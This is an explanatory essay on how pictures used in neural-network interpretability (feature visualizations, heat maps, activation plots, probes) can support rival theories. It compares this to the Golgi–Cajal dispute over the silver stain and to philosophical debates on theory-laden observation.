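# When the Same Picture of a Neural Network Supports Rival Theories

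## The pictures researchers make of a network's interior

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it produces its output. A large network contains billions of these numbers, too many to read, so researchers turn some of them into pictures, such as images that activate one part of the network, colored maps laid over a photograph, and scatter plots. They use these pictures as evidence for theories about the network's structure or what it computes.

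People can accept the same picture and still disagree about the theory it supports. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) published a map of the world drawn from the internal numbers of the language model Llama-2. Each dot stood for a place name given to the model, and most dots fell roughly in the right place. They took this as evidence that language models learn a coherent representation of the world, and not just a large collection of word statistics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Muddles about Models* that he had "little doubt in the results", but he rejected the conclusion. He argued that something inside a model can correlate with location without representing it, and noted that the map placed many North American cities in the Atlantic.

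### Neurons, layers and directions

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives from earlier neurons by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. In the image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined in *Zoom In*, the function is the ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and each layer passes its activations to the next. Language models also contain such neurons, in a block called the multilayer perceptron that recurs throughout the model.

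Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, and a photograph causes the previous layer to pass on the numbers 2 and 1. Neuron A has weights 2 and −1, so it computes 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. Neuron B has weights 1 and 2, so it computes 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The layer's activations are the pair (3, 4), which is also a point on a graph with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical. For another photograph, the previous layer passes on 1 and 4. Neuron A's sum is then −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, and neuron B's is 9, so the point is (0, 9). Researchers call the plane containing these points the activation space. For a real layer, the space has hundreds or thousands of axes, one per neuron.

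A direction in activation space is an arrow from the origin. Neuron A's direction is (1, 0), but a researcher can also measure along a mixture of A and B, such as (0.6, 0.8). To find how far a point extends along a direction, the researcher multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. The first photograph, at (3, 4), scores 3 along neuron A's direction. Along (0.6, 0.8) it scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and along (0.8, −0.6) it scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. The same photograph can therefore score 3, 5 or 0, depending on the direction.

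Researchers call a property of the input that a network represents, such as "curve" or "car", a feature. A feature may lie along a single neuron's axis or along a mixture of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect at least some features to lie on the axes. A function like the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own directions special. Where a network has no such function, one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have an identical model with different axes. A picture of one axis would then show only an arbitrary direction.

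### How each kind of picture is made

In feature visualization, a researcher picks a neuron and starts with an image of random noise. A computer works out whether a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the neuron's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats the process until the activation is very high. *Feature Visualization* (2017) applied this method to GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, the same image classifier that Olah and colleagues later examined. This kind of optimization is attractive because it can separate the features that activate a neuron from those that merely tend to appear with them in photographs.

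In its raw form, though, the method produces fine static that activates the neuron strongly but shows no recognizable object. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as blurring the image between steps, penalizing differences between neighboring pixels, or shifting and rotating the image slightly to favor patterns that still activate the neuron after they move. Some also use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This yields the most realistic images, but it may be unclear which parts came from the neuron and which from the second network.

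The finished image is also just one extreme example of what activates a neuron. For one GoogLeNet neuron, optimization produced an image of two eyes and some downward curves, apparently the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated a deliberately varied set of images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar color and texture.

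Finding top examples requires no optimization. The researcher runs a large collection of images or texts through the network, records a neuron's activation on each, and displays the few that score highest. Using real inputs is a clear advantage, but each one has many properties at once. If every photograph displayed shows a dog on grass, the researcher cannot tell whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. The choice of collection can also change the interpretation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators assigned very different meanings to the same directions, depending on the dataset that supplied the examples.

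A display of a neuron's highest activations also omits the weak and middling ones, and it doesn't show what the neuron does once it is active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

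A heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, colors each pixel or word of a single input by its estimated contribution to the network's output or to one neuron's activation. A common way to estimate the contribution is to calculate how much the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly. This is a local approximation, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that it can be a poor one. Suppose the output equals a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 3, a slight change has no effect, so the map shows no contribution from the pixel, even though blacking it out would take the output from 1 to 0. Researchers can black out regions and measure the effect directly, but this means showing the network images unlike any in its training data, and it may behave oddly on them. With either method, the map marks a location without identifying which property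 there the network responds to, so a highlighted patch on a dog's head could come from a network that detects heads or from one that detects fur.

A two-dimensional plot of activations shows many inputs at once, with one dot for each. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, each place name produces between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model, but the plot has only two axes, so it leaves out information. For example, if a layer had three neurons and the plot used the first two, activations of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) would appear at the same spot.

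The researcher has to choose which two directions to keep. Principal component analysis uses only the activations and keeps the directions along which the dots spread out most. Gurnee and Tegmark instead used the true latitude and longitude of many places to find the directions that best predicted those coordinates, then plotted other places they had left out of the fitting. They also tried principal components on the same activations and found that the first several mostly grouped the entries by type, so a plot of the top two would probably have shown clusters rather than a map.

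### Mixed neurons and the tools for studying them

Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to inputs that look unrelated to a human reader. This makes pictures of single neurons harder to use. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats some examples from the image classifier ResNet50: one neuron activated strongly on lipstick and wild boars, and another on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) remark in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that inputs that seem to have nothing in common may share a regularity nobody has noticed yet.

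Superposition is a theory about why such neurons exist. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. With two neurons, a network might place one feature along (1, 0), a second along (0, 1) and a third along (0.7, 0.7). Whenever the third is present, each of the others appears to be present at 0.7 of its full strength. This interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they then rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but began to store extra ones in overlapping directions when the features were rare.

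*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mainly distinguishes the observation that neurons are polysemantic from the theory of superposition, since the two are easily confused. Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not prove superposition. For example, if two features lie along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) in a space of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons.

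The main tool that grew out of the theory is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction matches one feature. Researchers then collect top examples for the directions, much as they would for neurons, and these examples have the same weaknesses. The rewriting also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

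A probe is a simple model that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. The fitted directions behind the Llama-2 map are a probe for latitude and longitude. When a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple model can extract, but Gurnee and Tegmark caution that this does not imply that the network uses the information.

An intervention tests whether the network uses an internal part. The researcher changes or removes the part and measures the effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". The researcher copies in an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that part carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test can't show whether the part also carries information the prompts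 share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

### Three ways a picture can fail to decide

A picture can fail to settle a dispute between two theories for three different reasons, which can occur together. The tool may have distorted the data or shown only a selection of it, the reader may have read a pattern into the picture, or both theories may predict the same picture.

Some distortion is built into the methods, since an optimized image depends on the constraints the researcher adds and a plot depends on the two directions the researcher keeps. A tool can also produce a result where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics picked out brain regions that seemed to track the emotions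 in the scenes. Méloux and colleagues argue that heat maps, probes and sparse autoencoders can likewise yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Even an accurate picture has to be interpreted, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that readers of top examples may project their own concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in activation space often seemed interpretable too, though less often than the directions of single neurons. A recognizable theme in a picture is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network treats that direction as a unit.

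Even with a perfect tool and a careful reader, the same picture could fit more than one theory. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this about their own map. A probe could produce a good map from a model that stored only the country of each place, and nothing about distance or position, by learning to put every city at the center of its country. Researchers also disagree about superposition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write that ample evidence supports it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now calls it the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, whose neuron for cat faces and car fronts he had helped to make famous. Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal had a similar disagreement over stained brain tissue a century earlier.

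The following sections concern these three problems, each of which has a different remedy. A researcher can check whether a tool distorts the picture by running it on a network whose workings she already knows. She can estimate how much of an interpretation comes from the reader by testing readers. If two theories predict the same picture, a sharper version will not help her choose between them, and she needs a measurement for which they predict different results.

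## A historical case: Golgi, Cajal and the silver stain

A nerve cell has a central body, several branching arms called dendrites and usually one long fiber, the axon, which splits into fine branches at its far end. In the late nineteenth century, anatomists disagreed about what happens where the branches of different cells meet. Some thought each cell was a separate unit that touched its neighbors, and others thought the branches merged into a continuous web. Camillo Golgi, an Italian physician, defended a version of the web theory, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish anatomist, argued that the cells were separate. Both relied on the silver stain that Golgi had invented. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1906 and contradicted each other in their lectures, which they gave a day apart.

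People often tell the story of Golgi and Cajal as a case of two theories based on one picture. Later instruments showed which theory was closer to the truth, so we can now ask what either man could have learned from the original picture.

### The black reaction

The dyes available before 1873, such as carmine and gold chloride, colored the bodies of nerve cells and the nearest parts of their branches. DeFelipe (2025) notes in *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method* that nobody could follow a thin axon to its end with these dyes. The German anatomist Joseph von Gerlach, who had improved several of them, proposed in the early 1870s that dendrites merge into a fine mesh from which some nerve fibers arise. This reticular theory, named from the Latin for a small net, was the leading view when Golgi set up a laboratory in his kitchen in Abbiategrasso, near Milan.

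*The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries* (Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues, 2019) describes Golgi's procedure. He first hardened a block of brain in a solution of potassium dichromate for one to 50 days or more, then moved it to a solution of silver nitrate. The two chemicals reacted inside the tissue to form silver chromate, an opaque solid that filled certain cells out to their fine branches. He cut the block into slices, washed them in alcohol, made them transparent with creosote and turpentine, and covered them with a thin layer of resin. Under the microscope, the filled cells looked black against pale yellow. He mounted the slices over a window in a wooden slide so that he could examine them from both sides.

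The silver fills only 1 to 5 percent of the cells, and nobody knows why (Bock, 2013, *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*). Filling so few cells turned out to be the method's great advantage. Suppose the branches of 1,000 cells run through the same small piece of tissue. A dye that colors all of them produces a solid tangle. An anatomist could see through a thinner slice, but cutting it would remove most of the branches. If silver fills only 20 of the cells, the anatomist can keep the slice thick and follow each one through clear tissue.

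If the silver stains a random 2 percent of cells, an anatomist looking at 1,000 cells can't see 980 of them. The chance that two given neighbors are both stained is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. The stain was therefore excellent for seeing the shape of a single cell but much less good for seeing where cells meet, which is what Golgi and Cajal disagreed about.

### What each man saw and inferred

Golgi used the stain to correct Gerlach. He found that dendrites end freely and do not merge into a mesh. He also found that axons, which anatomists had thought unbranched, give off side branches. In some cells the axon remained a recognizable fiber, but in others it divided repeatedly until he could no longer follow it as one.

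Golgi concluded that the fine branches of both kinds of axon, together with fibers arriving from elsewhere, enter a "diffuse nerve network" that runs through all the gray matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies. In *The neuron doctrine*, Golgi (1906) insisted that he had seen this network, "not as a simple hypothesis". His earlier captions are less definite. Bentivoglio and colleagues quote one from 1885, in which he explained that he could not follow an axon further because it became too thin, "destined to get lost in the diffuse net". He had lost sight of the fiber and inferred that it entered a net.

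His position was also less extreme than the usual account suggests. He reported fibers in the spinal cord that joined into a closed lattice, but he told his audience that the theory did not require fibers to fuse. Where bare fibers lay very close together, he said, contact was enough for an impulse to pass from one to another "in any direction". He rejected the independence of the individual cell, however. He thought nerve cells acted in large groups, and that the dendrites, some of which reached toward blood vessels, might help to feed the cell.

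Cajal saw good examples of the stain at the Madrid home of the psychiatrist Luis Simarro, in 1887 by his own account. A year later he published a study of the cerebellum of birds, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. He confirmed that dendrites end freely and claimed that axons do too. *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* (2025) quotes him as writing in 1889 that he had "never been able to see a mesh of such a network" in the cerebellum or any other region he had studied.

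The two lectures conflict most directly over the axons that small star-shaped cells in the outer layer of the cerebellum send toward the large Purkinje cells below. In *The structure and connexions of neurons*, Ramón y Cajal (1906) says these axons divide, wrap around the body of the Purkinje cell in a kind of basket, and end there. Golgi said he had verified that they "only pass near the cells of Purkinje" and continue into the network in the next layer down. Here the two men disagreed about where the stained fibers went, as well as how to interpret them.

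Cajal also argued that the baskets make sense if cells communicate by touching, because such elaborate wrappings enlarge the area of contact, but that they would be "incomprehensible within the hypothesis of continuity". This argument is reasonable but not very strong, because it depends on guessing what a structure is for. Golgi reasoned similarly when he said that the composition of his network clearly indicated its importance.

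A second inference proved more useful. In the eye, the nerve signal starts in the rods and cones and travels to the brain, so the order of the cells shows the direction of travel. Cajal noticed that the dendrites were on the receiving side and the axons on the sending side. He generalized this to the whole nervous system, proposing that impulses pass from the dendrites to the axon, and from the end of the axon to the next cell. Golgi objected that this doctrine could not be tested directly by physiology. But it did predict that impulses travel in only one direction, whereas Golgi's network allowed them to travel in any direction.

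### How much the theories shaped the pictures

Golgi's biographer, Paolo Mazzarello, described the controversy in 2018 as a dramatic case of theory driving how the same evidence was perceived. In his view, Golgi came to the slides with a holistic idea of the brain and Cajal with the idea of independent units. Philosophers call observation that depends on prior theory "theory-laden".

Golgi's drawings are the most striking support for this judgement. *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi* (Raviola and Mazzarello, 2011) compares those he published between 1873 and 1885 with those in his 1906 Nobel lecture. The early drawings of the cerebellum and of the olfactory bulb, which processes smell, show the branches of different axons as independent of one another. In the 1906 drawings, a network of joined fibers fills an entire layer of the cerebellum. Golgi described one of these as an exact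 reproduction from life.

It is harder to tell whether Golgi had come to see the tissue differently or only drew it differently. He made the later pictures for a lecture defending his theory, so he may have drawn what he wanted the audience to notice. He already believed in the network by 1885, yet he still drew separate axons in those years. The comparison is good evidence that theory affected what Golgi reported, but weaker evidence that it affected what he saw through the microscope.

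Cajal's conclusions and drawings also went beyond what his slides showed. He never saw the space between two nerve cells. According to Distillations' *A Cold Day in Stockholm* (2023), he took the absence of color in his preparations to represent it. His drawings were composites. De Carlos and Borrell (2007), in *A historical reflection of the contributions of Cajal and Golgi*, quote a 1927 letter in which he explained that he copied each cell precisely but combined cells from several slices in one drawing, a trick he said Golgi had used before him. Such a drawing alone therefore doesn't show which cells lay side by side in the tissue.

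### Different slides from the same method

Mazzarello's judgement also assumes that the two men had the same evidence. Both used the same basic chemistry, but Cajal changed the procedure so much that his slides differed from Golgi's in ways that mattered to the dispute.

Cajal found Golgi's original method unpredictable and adjusted the soaking times to the brain region, the species and the age of the animal. He also introduced double impregnation. According to Bock, after the first round of staining he put the tissue into a mixture of potassium dichromate and osmic acid for another day or two, then returned it to the earlier solution for 24 hours. This produced fuller and more reliable staining.

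His second change was to use embryos and very young animals. Many adult axons have a myelin sheath that keeps the silver out, so an adult axon may seem to vanish because the stain has failed. Most axons in an embryo have no sheath yet. The cells are also smaller, and De Carlos and Borrell quote Cajal's remark that at the right stage of development they "stand out completely in each section". The baskets around the Purkinje cells also start out simpler and become more intricate as the animal grows.

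The thickness of the slices probably mattered too. Bentivoglio and colleagues examined 38 slides from Golgi's laboratory and measured two of them at 150 to 200 micrometers, about twice the thickness that Cajal used. They could follow separate axons within a bundle, but where several bundles crossed, fibers at different depths overlapped. They suggest that Golgi lost track of individual axons at such crossings. This is a plausible explanation for the network he described, but the evidence is indirect. Most of Golgi's slides are lost, and five of the six that he signed in this collection are dated 1899, long after he formed his theory.

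The two men studied many of the same regions, including the cerebellum and the spinal cord, but they relied on different examples. In his lecture, Golgi singled out the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where the axons of many small cells divide into fine branches in a zone that incoming fibers also enter, so the zone looks like a common pool. Cajal recommended the retina, where the cells lie in three orderly rows and the contacts fall in the layers between them. The contrast in the age of their tissue is also imperfect, because Golgi mentioned using some newborn and fetal tissue in his spinal cord work.

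Cajal also checked his results with a stain that worked differently. Dendrites carry tiny projections called spines, which in a silver-stained slide could be mistaken for specks of stray silver. Bentivoglio and colleagues could see spines in Golgi's own slides, but Golgi left them out of his early descriptions, perhaps because he took them for debris. Cajal at first suspected that they were debris. He then noticed that they appeared on dendrites but not on cell bodies, which would be unexpected if they were random debris, and he found them again with methylene blue, a dye that contains no silver. He and others used the same dye to confirm the baskets.

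Other anatomists' reactions suggest that these improvements mattered. Albert von Kölliker, the most respected microscopist in Germany, had accepted the reticular theory. Cajal showed him his slides at a congress in Berlin in October 1889, and within months Kölliker confirmed the findings with his own preparations. If prior theory had fully determined what people saw, the slides should not have changed his mind. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (2018) treats the rise of the separate-cell theory as possible evidence that techniques drive theories.

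The difference in slides explains how the disagreement began better than why it lasted. Golgi turned from the nervous system to malaria in the mid-1880s, before Cajal had published any work using the stain. By 1906, though, he knew Cajal's work, and in his lecture he called the results of Cajal's newer silver method the finest and most important of their kind. He still maintained that no argument for the independence of the nerve cell would stand up to examination.

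### Why a light microscope could not decide

However good the slide, a light microscope could not resolve the gap between two nerve cells at a typical point of contact. Two objects blur into one if the distance between them is less than the wavelength of the light divided by twice the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The physicist Ernst Abbe set out the theory behind this limit in 1873, the year of Golgi's stain. Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometers and a very good lens has a numerical aperture of about 1.4, so the limit is 550 / (2 × 1.4), or roughly 200 nanometers. DeFelipe reports that the gap is typically 10 to 20 nanometers, at most about a tenth of that limit.

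This made the stain ambiguous at the junctions between cells, where the two theories disagreed. If both cells at a junction were black, the blur would hide a gap of 20 nanometers and the cells would look fused. If only one was black, it would appear to end freely, but it would look the same if the two cells were fused and the silver had stopped partway. Neither observation could rule out either theory, even with a cleaner stain or a more careful observer.

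Cajal had an answer to the second possibility. If the silver had stopped by accident, it should have stopped in varied places, but he found endings of the same form in the same places, in many species and with several stains. This made incomplete staining an unlikely explanation for most of what he saw. He admitted in Stockholm that it could not exclude bridges too fine for any of his methods to reveal. A future stain, he said, might reveal "some enigmatic system of filaments binding the neuronal whole", which he compared to creepers among the trees of a tropical forest.

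Not every mistake was due to this limit. A Purkinje cell's body is about 20 micrometers across, a hundred times larger than the smallest detail the microscope could show, so an observer with a suitable slide could check whether a basket surrounded it. Light microscopy showed that Cajal was right about where the axons of the star-shaped cells went, but it could not show whether a basket and the cell inside it were touching or fused.

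### Evidence from outside the stain

Three researchers had argued that nerve cells are separate before Cajal published his first paper using the stain. Wilhelm His, a Swiss anatomist working in Leipzig, reported in October 1886 that the nervous system of the human embryo begins as a mass of independent cells. Golgi replied in his Nobel lecture that cells that start out separate may join later. This is logically correct, so the embryo evidence counted only against versions of the web theory in which the cells are joined from the start.

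August Forel, a psychiatrist in Zurich, took his evidence from injured nerves. Cutting a bundle of nerve fibers makes the cells they belong to degenerate. If all cells formed one continuous web, the damage might spread through it, but if each cell is separate, the damage should stop at the cell's boundary. Forel reported in January 1887 that it stopped sharply at the cells whose fibers had been cut. The method's strength is that nobody has to see the gap between cells. Golgi dismissed this kind of evidence as "completely worthless" and held that such degeneration always involved wider territories. He had some grounds to object, because a web could also confine the damage if each stretch depended on the nearest cell body for its survival. Still, the separate-cell theory predicted Forel's result, but the web theory needed an extra assumption to explain it.

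Fridtjof Nansen, a Norwegian zoologist and later a famous polar explorer, went to Pavia in 1886 to learn the black reaction. He used it, among other methods, to study simple sea animals. He reasoned that if cells usually connected by fusing, he should have seen fusion often, but he had not found one certain case in a great many preparations. Nobody knew whether silver would have spread across a fused junction and blackened both cells, so it was unclear how much this proved.

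The physiologist Charles Sherrington approached the question by studying spinal reflexes. In a reflex such as pulling a hand away from something hot, a signal enters the spinal cord along sensory fibers and leaves along motor fibers to the muscles. Sherrington noted that signals travel this path in only one direction, even though a single nerve fiber can carry an impulse either way. Something at the junctions must therefore block signals from traveling backward. He thought this was probably a surface separating one cell from the next, and in 1897 he introduced the word "synapse" for the junction.

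Here the two theories predicted different results. Golgi's network allowed impulses to pass in any direction, while Cajal's scheme, worked out largely from the anatomy of the eye and nose, required them to pass in only one. One-way conduction still did not prove that nerve cells were separate, since a valve might conceivably exist inside a continuous fiber. Sherrington wrote only that the evidence pointed to a surface of separation in vertebrates, and he accepted reports that many nerve cells in invertebrates were continuous. He added that in several of those cases no one had been able to demonstrate one-way conduction, which is what one would expect if the separating surface was responsible for it.

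Most specialists had accepted that neurons were separate cells by the time of the Nobel lectures, but the opposition continued long afterwards. Golgi died in 1926 without changing his mind. In 1933, the year before his death, Cajal published another long defense of separate cells because articles supporting the web were still appearing.

The electron microscope ended the argument in the 1950s. An electron beam has a far shorter wavelength than visible light, so the microscope could resolve details of a few nanometers or less, and researchers had learned to preserve nerve tissue and slice it thinly enough to examine this way. George Palade and Sanford Palay, and separately Eduardo De Robertis and Stanley Bennett, who examined frogs and earthworms, photographed the junctions between nerve cells. These photographs could settle the matter because the theories predicted different results, one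 unbroken membrane if the cells were fused and two membranes if they were separate. The photographs showed that each cell had its own membrane, with a narrow space between the two.

### The exceptions and the reappraisal

Bock calls these images the final proof that nerve cells do not touch. This is generally right for chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that acts on the next. But some nerve cells also connect through gap junctions, which physiologists began to identify in the late 1950s. At a gap junction, the two membranes come within a few nanometers of each other, and protein channels connect the insides of the two cells. Electric current and small molecules pass through these channels, often in both directions. Each cell keeps its own membrane, so the cells are separate in Cajal's sense, but electrically they behave somewhat more as Golgi supposed.

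Comb jellies, transparent sea animals whose ancestors branched off very early in animal evolution, are a true exception. In 2023, Burkhardt and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of the nerve net of a young comb jelly, and found that its cells were fused, with one continuous membrane around them. A fused nerve net is therefore biologically possible, but this does not show that Golgi was right about the mammalian brain, and he would probably have agreed. When the Hungarian anatomist István Apáthy reported continuous fibers running between the nerve cells of worms, Golgi admired the work but told his Nobel audience that it could not support conclusions about vertebrates.

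Recent accounts are more favorable to Golgi than older ones. In The Transmitter's *'Sacred objects' display discredits Golgi and Ramón y Cajal's rivalry*, the neuroscientist Daniel Colón Ramos, who curated an exhibition of both men's drawings at Yale, argues that they "were collaborators" and that neither would have had his place in history without the other. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The Peabody ponders perception* describes them as "as much antagonists as collaborators", which fits their dealings better. When Cajal wrote to Golgi in 1889 about his results and asked to visit, Golgi sent back a paper on malaria. The two first met in Stockholm in 1906.

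The case for a joint achievement is stronger when it rests on what each man contributed. Golgi supplied the stain and described the free endings of dendrites and the side branches of axons, and Cajal built on all three. A 2023 review in *Brain Structure and Function* goes further and calls their views of the brain "highly complementary". That is fair to Golgi's belief that nerve cells act in large groups, since separate cells can do so. But it doesn't fit their views on the axons of the star-shaped cells in the cerebellum, where Cajal was right that the axons end in baskets around the Purkinje cells.

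## The philosophical argument: how far theory shapes observation

Mazzarello thought theory drove how Golgi and Cajal perceived their slides. If all scientific observation worked that way, no picture could settle a dispute, because each side would see its own theory confirmed in it. Several philosophers of the mid-twentieth century came close to this conclusion. Their critics mostly accepted that theory affects observation, but argued that it leaves scientists enough common ground to test their theories.

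### From Duhem to Kuhn

The idea is usually associated with work from the late 1950s and early 1960s, but Wikipedia's *Theory-ladenness* traces it to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, about 50 years earlier. Duhem imagined a visitor to a laboratory who sees an iron bar swinging and a spot of light moving along a scale. The visitor asks what the physicist is doing, and the physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Both can see the spot of light, but turning its movement into a measurement of resistance takes a good deal of electrical theory. If that theory is wrong, the measurement may be wrong too, even though both of them saw the movement accurately.

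The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Sun circles the Earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believed the reverse, watching the dawn together. Hanson argued that Tycho sees the Sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a Sun that stays still. He thought it was too easy to say that they see the same thing and interpret it differently, and that this failed to explain why scientists disagree. Hanson compared such cases to drawings that can be seen in two ways. In *Can Frames Solve the Problem of Theory-Laden Observation?*, Lund credits this comparison with a decisive influence on Thomas Kuhn.

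Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model problems, and that a change of paradigm changes what they see. He relied partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong color, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing ordinary cards and noticed something odd only after repeated exposures. The experiment gives Kuhn weaker support than he needed, because the participants only glimpsed each card and eventually described the odd ones correctly, despite what they knew about playing cards.

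### Four ways for theory to enter

Theory can affect what people perceive, what they attend to, how they describe their observations and which instruments they trust. These effects are easy to confuse, and some are much easier to correct than others.

The physicist Arthur Worthington published drawings of symmetrical splashes, although he had evidently seen, at least sometimes, that splashes were irregular. He had decided that the irregularity didn't matter, so this is a less clear case of distorted perception than it first seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes how he studied falling drops of milk in 1875 by lighting them with a flash and drawing the splash from memory. In the drawings he published, the rays spread evenly from the center. When he began photographing splashes in 1894, he was shocked to find that they were irregular.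 He then went back to his old drawings and found some irregular splashes, which he had set aside as accidents.

Kuhn gave an example in which theory affects what observers attend to without making them misperceive anything. A follower of Aristotle who watched a stone swinging on a string would record its weight, the height from which it fell and the time it took to come to rest, because he would think of it as falling with difficulty toward the center of the Earth. Galileo would record the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing. Both records could be accurate, but the Aristotelian's would be useless for testing Galileo's theory. Fixing this would require repeating the experiment and measuring the missing quantities.

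Observers can describe the same sight more or less cautiously. A doctor who looks at a feverish patient might report red spots, symptoms of measles or a case of measles, and each report assumes more than the one before. Two doctors who disagree about whether the patient has measles can usually still agree that there are red spots. Similarly, two researchers who disagree about whether a neuron detects cars may still agree that the images that activate it most contain round, dark shapes near the bottom.

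It is harder to do without trust in an instrument. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever only if the thermometer responds to temperature in the way the doctor assumes, whether or not she has ever thought about it. A colored map from a brain scanner depends on assumptions about magnetism, blood oxygen, nerve cells and statistics. Pictures of neural networks are more like the brain scan. Nobody can look directly at a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers need a tool to make it visible, and any such tool has assumptions built into it.

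A tool that assumes the theory a researcher wants to test can still produce evidence against it, so the test need not be circular. When Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny drops of oil, he designed the experiment on the assumption that charge comes in equal units. But the drops could still have carried charges that were not multiples of any common unit, which would have been evidence against his theory. He did more harm by selecting his data. Next to the measurements for one drop in April 1912 he wrote "Publish", but after calculating a charge that disagreed with his other results, he wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out without explanation.

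### Can beliefs change what a person sees?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the possibility of neutral observation against Hanson and Kuhn in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984). He granted their premise that the light reaching the eye never determines what is in front of it, since a small nearby object and a large distant one can produce the same image. The visual system must therefore use background assumptions to choose between the possibilities. Kuhn and others had concluded that what scientists see depends on their theories. Fodor pointed out that this follows only if vision can draw on everything a person believes, and he argued that it cannot.

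His main evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, whose fins extend away from the line. The second line looks longer. In the explanation Fodor used, the visual system treats the arrowheads as corners of solid objects and takes the second line to be farther away. A more distant line must be longer to produce an image of the same size, so the second line looks longer. This is a kind of inference from assumptions about the world. Yet people who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see one as longer, so vision apparently uses some assumptions but is unaffected by other things the viewer believes.

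If vision cannot use theories in physics, then physicists with opposing theories can look at a dial and see the pointer in the same place. Fodor made this claim only about how things look. What people believe after looking also depends on everything else they know, so nobody familiar with the illusion believes that the lines differ. He also thought that Hanson had asked the wrong question. Because evidence never proves a theory conclusively, Fodor expected scientists to disagree and wanted to explain why they agree so often. Part of his answer was that they can see when a prediction of their favorite theory fails.

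The philosopher Paul Churchland (1988) objected in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* that if everyone's vision has the same assumptions built in, people will agree, but they may all be wrong. He called this "a universal dogmatism, not an innocent Eden of objectivity and neutrality". He also denied that vision is sealed off from what people learn. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt within a week or so, and feel disoriented again when they take the lenses off. Similarly, trained musicians recognize chords that other people hear only as a pleasant sound. He added that nobody had claimed that merely adopting a theory changes perception, since the change takes long practice.

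Churchland's other argument would hold even if beliefs could not affect vision at all. He imagined a community whose members grow up believing that heat is a fluid called caloric. When they touch a hot kettle, they report, without conscious reasoning, that its caloric is under high pressure. Their nerves work like anyone else's, but they report what they observe in terms of a false theory.

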